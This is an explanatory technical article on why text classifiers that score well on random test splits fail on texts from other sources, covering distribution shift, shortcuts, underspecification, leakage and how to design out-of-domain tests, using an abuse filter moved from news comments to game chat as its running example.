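# Testing text classifiers outside their training data: why they fail in use, and how to design and report the tests

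## Text classifiers, test sets and the texts they meet in use

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters do this with email. Others sort news stories by topic or product reviews by sentiment, and online platforms use classifiers to find abuse in comments and chat. The simplest classifiers have two classes. The positive class is what the classifier is meant to find, such as abusive messages, and the negative class is everything else.

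Developers usually judge a classifier on labelled texts kept out of training. Those texts nearly always come from the same collection as the training texts, while the texts that arrive after launch often come from somewhere else. Suppose a company trains a classifier to flag abuse using comments from news sites, gets an excellent test result, and then uses it on the chat in an online game. There it misses much of the abuse and flags many harmless lines. The test result was correct for news comments, but the test included no game chat.

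### From a text to a score and a label

Most classifiers compute a score for the text, usually between 0 and 1, and assign the positive label if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more texts, both correctly and incorrectly. How the score is computed depends on the kind of classifier.

A fine-tuned encoder starts from a neural network, such as BERT, that turns text into lists of numbers called vectors. BERT splits the text into tokens (words and pieces of words), adds a special marker at the front, and computes a vector for each. Developers take the marker's vector h(x) as a summary of the whole text x and put a small linear layer on top of it:

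$$s(x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b)$$

Here w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on labelled texts adjusts w, b and the encoder's weights together. Valdes Gonzalez (2026) trains three encoders of the BERT family this way in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*.

A probe uses much the same formula, but h(x) comes from the internal states of a large language model whose weights are fixed, and training adjusts only the small classifier on top. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal state at the last token of a sentence. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) computes a value at every token and averages the values. Probes add very little computation when a language model is already processing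 the text, because they reuse its internal states. Probing measures whether information is available in the model, not whether the model uses it (*What do your logits know?*, 2026), so an accurate probe does not show how the model itself works.

A prompted classifier needs no labelled training texts. Its developers write an instruction and a policy, add the text to be classified, and ask a language model for a label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this setup for moderation. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, built a prompted classifier for chat on the streaming site Twitch. They gave a language model, Phi4, Twitch's definitions of harmful messages and the preceding ten seconds of chat, and asked it for a yes or a no. In 0.06% of cases it gave neither. Such a classifier returns a decision directly,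 so it may have no threshold to adjust.

Developers can get a score from a prompted classifier in three common ways. They can read the probabilities that the model assigns to each label's tokens, prompt it to state its confidence, or sample the answer several times and count how often the majority answer appears. Cook and Song (2026) compared these methods on eleven open models in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* and found that token probabilities were clearly the best guide to which answers were right. However, many commercial services do not return token probabilities.

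Stated confidence can also take so few values that there are very few places to put a threshold. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence scores across SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of predictions left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available threshold raised accuracy above 98% but set aside 39.7% of predictions.

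### What a random split estimates

Developers normally divide a labelled dataset into three parts, usually at random. They fit the classifier's weights on the training set and use the validation set for the remaining choices, such as when to stop training, which version to keep and where to set the threshold. They should leave the test set untouched until the end. Valdes Gonzalez, for instance, divides SST-2 into 47,144 texts for training, 10,102 for validation and 10,103 for testing, with the same class proportions in each part.

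What that procedure estimates has an exact statement. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, start from a loss ℓ, the cost of a prediction: 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, in the simplest version. The risk of a classifier h is its expected loss. Write $p_S$ for the distribution from which the training texts and their labels come, and $p_T$ for the distribution in use. There are then two risks:

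$$R_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}[\ell(h(x),y)] \qquad R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, these are the error rates on the two kinds of text. A random split makes the test texts fresh draws from $p_S$, so the average loss on them is a good estimate of the source risk $R_S$. A standard bound that Kouw and Loog give implies that, with 10,000 independent test texts, the true source error is at most 1.4 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. This holds for any classifier fixed before the test.

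That bound does not depend on $p_T$. The difference $R_T - R_S$, which *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls the adaptation error, can be large or small whatever the test score, and ten times as many test texts from the same source would not narrow the range of values it could take. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore accepts a random split as good enough only when training and test texts share a distribution.

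A domain is a body of texts with a common origin, such as a website, a genre or a period. A source is the dataset or collection process that a text comes from, and one domain may have several sources. An in-distribution test uses held-out texts from the same sources as the training texts. An out-of-domain test uses texts from sources or domains that were not used in training or tuning.

### Three failures that share the name overfitting

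People tend to call a classifier overfitted when it performs worse in use than expected. The word covers three different failures, and a random test split reveals only one of them.

In the textbook sense, overfitting means fitting the training sample too closely. A flexible classifier can learn chance patterns in its training texts, to the point of making no errors on them, and then do worse on new texts from the same source. A random test split detects this because those patterns do not recur in another sample, provided the two samples are separate. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned document pages and found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. A classifier can score well on those pages by memorising the training set.

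Overfitting to the dataset means learning regularities that hold throughout the dataset, including its test part, but fail elsewhere (such features are called shortcuts). The pages in the RVL-CDIP benchmark come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and 92% of them carry identification codes. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on features of the codes alone, and it put 69% of pages into the right one of sixteen categories. The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%. But when they tested models trained on the benchmark, using documents from other sources, accuracy fell by 14 to 28 points for models that use only the page image and by 3 to 4 points for models that use the text. A random test split cannot reveal this failure, because shortcuts work as well on the test part as on the training part.

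Researchers overfit to a benchmark when they try one model after another on the same test set and keep what scores best, because part of the gain is luck with those particular texts. With 10,000 test texts, the bound from Kouw and Loog gives a margin of 1.4 points for a single classifier and 2.3 for the best of 1,000. Even this assumes that nobody used earlier scores to choose later candidates. Scores on the reused test set cannot reveal the overfitting, but scores on a new random sample from the same source can.

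Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, drew such a sample for SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark built from Wikipedia articles. They built a new test set by the original method and ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on it. Although the old test set had been heavily reused for years, F1 scores, which measure word overlap with a correct answer, differed by only 1.5 points on average between the old and new Wikipedia questions, and the later models showed no sign of having overfitted to the old set. The researchers then applied the same method to other texts. The models lost 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human answerers lost at most 3.0. On this benchmark, at least, the change of source did far more harm than reuse of the test set.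 These models are now old, but the 2026 audit of RVL-CDIP also found large losses on documents from other sources.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data in use. Theorists distinguish three pure cases by which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) of texts x and labels y changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of texts p(x) changes, while the right label for any given text, p(y | x), stays the same. The texts may differ in length, for example. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) counted an average of 54.63 words per comment in a set of news-site comments, and averages between 2.4 and 4.0 words per chat line in three games. "You are an idiot" is abusive in both places, but lines that short are rare in the news-site comments and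 normal in game chat.

In label shift, also called prior shift, the class proportions p(y) change while the distribution of texts within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Fuchs and colleagues' classifier labelled 2.4% of about 20 million Twitch messages as toxic, but the share ranged from 0.7% in *Minecraft* streams to 4.0% in *Red Dead Redemption 2* streams. Moving a classifier from one game to the other would be a pure label shift if toxic messages looked the same in both. They probably differ somewhat, because the kinds of toxicity also varied from game to game.

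In concept shift, p(y | x) changes because the meaning of the label changes, so the same text should get a different label. For example, "ez", short for "easy", is harmless in most places, but after a match of the game *Dota 2* it taunts the losers. Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CONDA*, had their annotators generally treat it as a taunt. Their guidelines also counted swearing as harmless if it was not aimed at anyone, though a news site might well label it differently. Labels can also change meaning over time. *Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) reports that this has happened to the categories of toxicity at the games company Ubisoft.

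Different kinds of shift take different evidence to detect. A sample of unlabelled chat is enough to show that the lines are shorter, but *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that detecting concept shift takes labelled texts from both domains. The company that moves its classifier from news comments to game chat should expect all three shifts at once.

### Rates, precision, F1 and AUROC

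Suppose the company tests its classifier on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 harmless news comments, and later on a sample of game chat that is also half abusive and half harmless.

| | News comments | Game chat |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive texts flagged, of 1,000 | 910 | 600 |
| Harmless texts flagged, of 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 91% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 70% |
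| Precision | 98.9% | 75% |
| F1 | 94.8% | 66.7% |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positive texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative texts that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it labels correctly. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positive, which on game chat is 600 out of 800. F1 combines precision P and the true positive rate R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The transfer gap is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-domain score on the same metric. Here it is 25 points in accuracy and 28 in F1.

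Half the messages in each sample are abusive, compared with only 0.5% in the company's live game chat. Precision depends heavily on this share, called the base rate, so the 75% in the table is almost no guide to precision in the live system. Accuracy is also misleading when one class dominates. Weld and colleagues trained a classifier on comments from Fox News discussion threads and tested it on *Dota 2* chat, where it was right 80.6% of the time. Since 80.3% of the messages in their dataset were not toxic, a program that never flagged anything would have done about as well.

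AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The rates at a single threshold do not determine it. A true positive rate of 60% with a false positive rate of 20% is compatible with any AUROC from 0.48 to 0.92, so the company cannot yet tell whether its classifier has lost the ability to separate abuse from banter or only needs a different threshold for chat. Studies of prompted classifiers sometimes use the same name for the probability that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Cook and Song report values of 0.74 to 0.77 on this measure for token-probability methods. These values are not comparable with an AUROC for abusive against harmless texts.

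The invented numbers are plausible. In 2023 Yang and colleagues trained a BERT-based classifier on news-site comments. It scored 95.47 on held-out comments, apparently in F1 averaged over the classes and weighted by class size. It scored 81.88 on chat from *Dota 2*, 75.77 on *For Honor* and 67.49 on *Rainbow Six Siege*. A classifier of the same design trained on *Rainbow Six Siege* chat scored 85.38 on that game, so the chat being harder to classify explains less than half of the drop from 95.47 to 67.49.

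Prompted classifiers have since offered a way to avoid training on the wrong source. Fuchs and colleagues used one on Twitch that reached an F1 of 94.5% on a general toxicity dataset, compared with 92.3% for an earlier fine-tuned encoder. They also compared its ratings with those of three human raters on 100 Twitch chat messages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the raters averaged 0.53, and the raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.55.

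## Why a classifier can pass its test and fail in use

Several mechanisms can produce a drop like the company's, from 95% accuracy on news comments to 70% on game chat.

### Shortcuts

A toy example shows why classifiers learn shortcuts. Suppose half the comments in a training set are abusive and a classifier can use only two features. The content feature is an insult aimed at somebody, which predicts the correct label 85% of the time in text from any source. The formatting feature is a space at the end of the comment, which the website's moderation tool happened to leave on nearly all the abusive comments and on few of the others. The space predicts the correct label 98% of the time in this source, but only 50% of the time in text from anywhere else, where it occurs at random.

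| Accuracy of the rule | Training texts | Random test split | Texts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Formatting only | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Best combination for the training source | 98% | 98% | 50% |

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its average loss, usually the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label. A classifier that always gives each of the two labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Using the content feature alone can reduce that to 0.42, and using the formatting feature alone, the space, can reduce it to 0.10, so training leads the classifier to rely on the space. The developers then test it on a random split of the same data, where the space is as reliable as it was in training, so relying on the space gives 98% accuracy, compared with 85% for relying on the content.

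Using both features does not help. If the two features err independently, the best weight for each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for content and ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 for formatting. Formatting has the larger weight, so it determines the label whenever the two disagree, and the combined classifier gives the same labels as one that uses only the space. Its scores still contain some information about content. If the space never occurs in the new source, every text gets the same penalty for lacking it, and a lower threshold restores the full 85% accuracy. If the space occurs at random, no threshold gives more than 67.5%.

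Adding texts from other sources helps only if there are enough of them. If a share q of the training texts comes from sources where the space is unrelated to the label, the space's accuracy in training is 0.98 − 0.48q, which falls to the other feature's 0.85 when q is 0.27. Below that share, the classifier still follows the space whenever the two features disagree. Features that reveal which dataset a text came from often behave this way.

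Real classifiers pick up weaker cues than this one. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggested diagnosis that had no evidence behind it but was right 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly without a suggestion, and 37.0% when the same evidence came with a misleading one. The model may already have tended to follow suggestions before fine-tuning, so the training data may not explain the whole drop.

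### Labels predictable from half the input

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in text comes from natural language inference (NLI). The classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

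Each label in SNLI describes the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, so it should be hard to predict without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

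The workers' habits explain this. They often contradicted a premise by negating something or writing that somebody was asleep, and they wrote entailed sentences by replacing specific words with general ones. Their instructions included an example in which dogs in a field became "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most closely associated with entailment. Researchers call patterns annotation artefacts when they come from how people produced the data and have nothing to do with the task.

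MultiNLI has two test sets, one from the genres in its training data and one from other genres. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 53.9% on the first and 52.3% on the second, while always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. The hypotheses in both sets were collected in the same way, and their artefacts predicted the labels almost as well in the new genres. An out-of-domain test can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut if its texts were collected in the same way as the training data.

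Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled the example correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Removing the easy examples from the training data does not fully solve the problem, because once the contradictions containing "no" are gone, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

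Other NLI datasets had the same weakness. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) cites an experiment by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only classifiers did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that such classifiers do poorly on a dataset whose writers were trying to make a model fail, so the weakness depends a good deal on how the data is collected.

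Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the labels easier to predict from the hypotheses alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. BERT classifiers that read only the resulting hypotheses predicted the correct label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses were especially repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set of about 134,000 pairs that GPT-4 helped create.

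The classifier, which was trained on SNLI hypotheses and never given a premise, scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the hypotheses from GPT-4. Anyone who used the GPT-4 data as an out-of-domain test would have found a transfer gap of minus 16 points.

### HANS and the syntactic heuristics

Shortcuts can also involve both sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built around three rules of thumb that usually give the right answer in NLI data.

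| Heuristic | The premise entails... | A pair where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | any run of consecutive words in it | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

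For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it does not, with 1,000 pairs generated from each template. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did well on the MultiNLI test set and were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the heuristic works. On the pairs where it fails, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%.

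A model trained on MultiNLI gains little by learning anything better than the overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 have negation in the premise only, and a model can get those right by learning another shortcut. The 261 are also a tiny share of the roughly 392,000 training examples. If a random test split has the same proportions, a classifier that gets every contradicting example wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

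In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested the causal link directly by further training classifiers built on the language model Llama-2-7B. They used generated examples, selected so that full word overlap occurred only in cases of entailment. Accuracy on the HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment fell towards zero. Training on generated examples without that selection had no consistent effect.

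Fine-tuned models much larger than BERT still have the problem. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on part of MultiNLI, and it scored 92.0% on MultiNLI, 99.9% on the HANS pairs with entailment and 39.2% on those without. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 45.1% on the pairs without entailment. A training method that added written guidance about the task raised the scores on those pairs to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen, which is still no better than guessing.

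Results from prompting are more encouraging. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave models with up to 405 billion parameters a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning them on NLI. The larger models did clearly better on HANS. Perhaps the heuristic comes from fine-tuning on MultiNLI, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle that.

### Underspecification

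In the toy case, the space was the better predictor in the training source. Suppose instead that it occurs there on exactly the comments that contain an insult. The two features then always agree, and a classifier can divide a given total weight between them in any way without changing its labels, loss or test score there. The division it learns depends on accidents of training. Outside that source, accuracy is 85% with all the weight on content and 50% with all of it on the space.

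D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out scores in the training domain. They distinguish this from structural failure, where a predictor that uses a shortcut scores better than one that doesn't. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information missing from the images, so the best classifier for those images had to use the marks.

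Repeated training can help distinguish structural causes of failure from underspecification. The developers train the model several times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and test each resulting model on data from elsewhere. If all the models fail in the same way, the cause is probably structural. Widely varying results suggest underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

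The best-known demonstration with text is by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the small classification layer on top and the order of the training examples. Their in-distribution test was MultiNLI's development set, which they did not use in training.

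| Accuracy over 100 runs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, where lexical overlap fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – of which subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – of which passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, where subsequence fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, where constituent fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On MultiNLI, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. On HANS, one run was always wrong about pairs in which the subject and object were swapped, while another was right about two in three. The extreme variation was mostly in the lexical overlap pairs. But even among those, every run failed on passive sentences, so a better random seed would have helped with the swapped sentences but not with the passives.

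The good and bad runs reached different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that partly learned the syntax and those that followed the heuristic lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. Longer training on MultiNLI would therefore probably not turn one into the other.

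Choosing the classifier with the best test score does not help either. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained sets of image classifiers constrained to use different features. The classifiers' accuracy was similar in the training domain but differed outside it. They conclude that one cannot use in-domain scores to identify the best model for another domain without further assumptions about the task.

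Recent work on larger models gives only a partial answer to whether seeds still matter this much:

- Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of language models that differ only in seed. Late in training the larger models became more alike again, while the smaller ones never did.
- Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and still found outlier runs.
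- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines addition problems longer than those in training. Some seeds succeed and others fail, and average accuracy improves gradually with model size.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 across five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning. That is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points on the task's own test data.

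Good runs seem more likely with larger classifiers, but none of these studies repeats the BERT experiment on a classifier with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues show that classifiers of that size still use the overlap heuristic, but don't report how much this varies between seeds on HANS. An out-of-domain score describes one trained classifier and may not apply to the next. If the company retrains on the same news comments with a new seed, accuracy on news may stay at 95% while accuracy on chat moves well away from 70%.

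### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when test texts or their labels reach the training process. The simplest form is duplication. If a share d of the test texts have copies in the training set, and the classifier gets all of those right, its measured accuracy is d + (1 − d)a, where a is its accuracy on new texts. In RVL-CDIP, the scanned-page benchmark mentioned earlier, d is 35.2%, so a classifier that is right on 90% of new pages could score 93.5%.

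Larson and Leach found nearly the same rate of copies in the validation part of RVL-CDIP as in the test part. They infer that the collection already contained the copies and that a random split spread them across all the parts.

They also found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test set has the same error rate, a system that classified every page correctly would score about 90%. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%, so that model must be reproducing many of the wrong labels. Even so, label errors can lower a score while leakage raises it. When Larson and Leach corrected all the defects they had found and retrained 13 models, the models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher, presumably because correcting the labels raised the scores more than removing the duplicates lowered them.

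Test texts can also leak into a language model through its pre-training data. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers on RVL-CDIP and found that 22 used models pre-trained on the archive that supplied the benchmark, or on a corpus derived from it. Such overlap does not always raise the score. Madaan and colleagues pre-trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and searched the NLI test sets for sequences of eight tokens that also occurred in the pre-training data. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped, but this hardly raised the scores. They suspect that the models had seen the premises, which come from public texts, but not the complete test examples. The risk is greater with public datasets that print the label next to the text.

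### Selection by repeated testing

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measures how much of a top test score is luck for BERT-base, fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate, on the whole distribution the test set was drawn from, was only 0.21 points. The runs in the top 15% on validation data were just 0.09 points better than average on test data.

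Suppose a team trains 100 such versions and reports the best test score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 2 points. The expected real advantage of that version is about 0.14 points.

Repeated selection also favours the design that best exploits the dataset's shortcuts. In the toy case, a team that compares ten designs will keep one that uses the trailing space, and that design will still score well on every new sample from that website.

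A whole field can also rely on a single dataset. Of the 34 papers on RVL-CDIP, 23 use no other dataset to test document classification. Two successive upgrades of LayoutLM, a well-known model for documents, improved accuracy by 0.82 and 0.19 percentage points. Larson and Leach found larger differences, of 4.1 to 8.3 points, when they kept the model fixed and changed the software that reads the text off the page.

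### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theory does offer a guarantee about error in a new domain. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns tasks with two classes and holds for every classifier h in a class H, such as all the classifiers that one network design can represent. With $R_S$ and $R_T$ again standing for the error rates on the source and on the new domain (the target), it states that

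$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + D + \lambda$$

The first term is the source error. The second is a divergence between the two kinds of text:

$$D = \sup_{h_1, h_2 \in H} \left| \Pr_S[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)] - \Pr_T[h_1(x) \ne h_2(x)] \right|$$

To find D, take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on source texts and on target texts. D is the largest difference that any pair can produce. It involves no labels, so unlabelled texts are enough to estimate it. The third term is the error of the best joint classifier, the one in H with the lowest combined error on the two domains:

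$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \left[ R_S(h') + R_T(h') \right]$$

The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. If $h$ is wrong about a target text, then either $h^*$ is wrong about it too or the two disagree, so $R_T(h)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most $D$ higher than it is on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

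Nobody can know λ without target labels. Suppose two games have identical chat, but only one game's moderators count "ez" as abuse. D is the same for both games because the chat is identical, and the source error is also the same. But λ can be small for one game and large for the other, because if a game's definition of abuse differs from the one used to label the source data, there may be no single classifier that suits both. Developers often assume that λ is small. If they had enough labelled chat to estimate it, they could measure the classifier's error on chat directly and would not need the bound.

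D is also a problem because it is a worst case over all pairs of classifiers, including useless ones. For example, a classifier that flags every text of fewer than ten words and one that flags nothing disagree on nearly every line of chat but on very few news comments, so D is close to 1 for any class that contains both. If D is 0.9, the upper bound on the company's chat error is 95% plus λ, while the measured error is 30%.

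Estimating D from samples adds another term to the bound. This term is small only when the number of sampled texts is much larger than the VC dimension of the class of classifiers. VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, and for neural networks it grows with the number of weights, which is more than 100 million in BERT.

The bound does not help with choosing a classifier either, even when every term is known. D and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound ranks classifiers by source error alone, just as a random test split does. Suppose H contains only the content and formatting rules from the toy case. They disagree on 16.4% of texts in the training source and on 50% elsewhere, so D is 0.336. The content rule has the lower combined error, so λ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The bound on target error is then 66% for the formatting rule and 79% for the content rule, while their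 actual target errors are 50% and 15%.

A modest number of labelled texts from the new domain gives a far tighter limit on the error. The company measured its 30% error on 2,000 labelled lines of chat, half of them abusive. If nobody used those lines to build the classifier, the standard bound for a fixed classifier limits the true error to at most 33% on chat with the same proportion of abuse, with 95% confidence.

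## Choosing datasets for an out-of-domain test

The 33% limit on the classifier's chat error holds only for chat like the 2,000 lines the company labelled. If those lines all came from one week, or if the labellers followed the news site's rules, the classifier could do much worse on the rest of the chat. The team therefore has to choose its datasets first.

### Describing the use

Before looking for data, the team should write down who writes the texts the classifier will handle, how long the texts are, their language and period, how many are positive, and which rule decides the label. Comparing this description with the training data gives a list of shifts to test. The company's list might look like this, with text lengths that Yang and colleagues counted in real news comments and game chat.

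| | News comments | Game chat | A set that tests the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Readers reacting to an article | Players in the middle of a match | Chat from another game |
| Length | About 55 words | 2 to 4 words | The shortest news comments |
| Language | Mostly full sentences | Abbreviations and game terms | Chat without much abuse in it, to count false alarms |
| Period | Before training | After launch, with new slang | The most recent chat |
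| Share of abuse | Half of the test sample | 0.5% | None needed |
| Labelling rule | All swearing counts | Only abuse aimed at somebody counts | Chat labelled under the game's rule |

A sample of the game's own chat, labelled under the game's rule, contains all of these shifts. The company most needs the score on this sample, but a low score would not show which shift caused it. The other sets change less. For instance, the shortest news comments come from the same websites as the rest and were labelled by the same people, so they differ mainly in length. The company needs no separate dataset to test the share of abuse, because it can calculate the effect of that share from the true and false positive rates.

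Labelling chat is expensive when abuse is rare. If 0.5% of lines are abusive, a team has to label about 200,000 random lines to find 1,000 abusive ones. Teams therefore tend to search for likely positives, and the way they search limits what the test can find. If a team searches with a list of swear words, its sample will contain no abuse without them, and the measured true positive rate will be too high for a classifier that relies on the same words. Player reports avoid this problem, but players don't report all abuse.

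Public datasets are a poor guide to the base rate for the same reason. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) used sixteen hate-speech datasets in four languages, and the share of hateful texts ranged from 6% to 83%. They also had four language models label about 240,000 texts from forums and similar web pages. Between 1.3% and 2.0% of these were labelled hateful, depending on how they combined the models' answers.

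### Matching the labels

Two datasets can use the same name for the positive class but define it differently. Hate speech is the best-studied case. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes how legal definitions tend to concentrate on incitement, while others include milder forms such as calls for exclusion, and how classifiers trained on one dataset overfit to its definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks down twenty definitions from research, law and platform policies into fourteen elements. In its scheme, offensive language is content with malevolent intentions towards a person or group. It becomes hate speech only if the attack is also motivated by characteristics attributed to a group and shared by its members, so "You are an idiot" is offensive but not hate speech.

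Researchers who combine many datasets often merge categories. Dang and colleagues reduced the labels in all sixteen of their datasets to "hate" and "neutral", which meant that in three of them, texts labelled hateful and texts labelled offensive both became "hate". They warn that this may inflate apparent recall on datasets whose original positive class was broader.

An invented dataset shows how large the effect can be. It has 100 hateful texts, 700 that are offensive but not hateful, and 200 harmless ones. A classifier that has mostly learned to spot swearing flags 50 of the hateful texts, 665 of the offensive ones and 10 of the harmless ones.

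| | "Offensive" merged into "hate" | Only hateful texts count |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 715 of 800, or 89% | 50 of 100, or 50% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 200, or 5% | 675 of 900, or 75% |

The predictions are the same in both columns. Merging can also make a good classifier look bad. For example, a classifier that follows the narrow definition might flag 90 of the hateful texts and 70 of the offensive ones. Its true positive rate would be 90% on hate speech, but 20% when the hateful and offensive classes are merged.

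The right mapping therefore depends on the rule in use, and it helps to write that rule as yes-or-no questions. Girón and colleagues break hate speech down into ten such questions, beginning with whether the text targets somebody for a protected characteristic and whether it is hostile. The company would need different questions, such as whether the line is aimed at somebody. It can then use each dataset's annotation guidelines to answer the questions for every category. If the answers are the same for all the texts in a category, the company can map that category to "abusive" or "harmless". If a category contains both abusive and harmless texts, as "profanity" would under the game's rule, the company has to relabel the texts or leave the category out.

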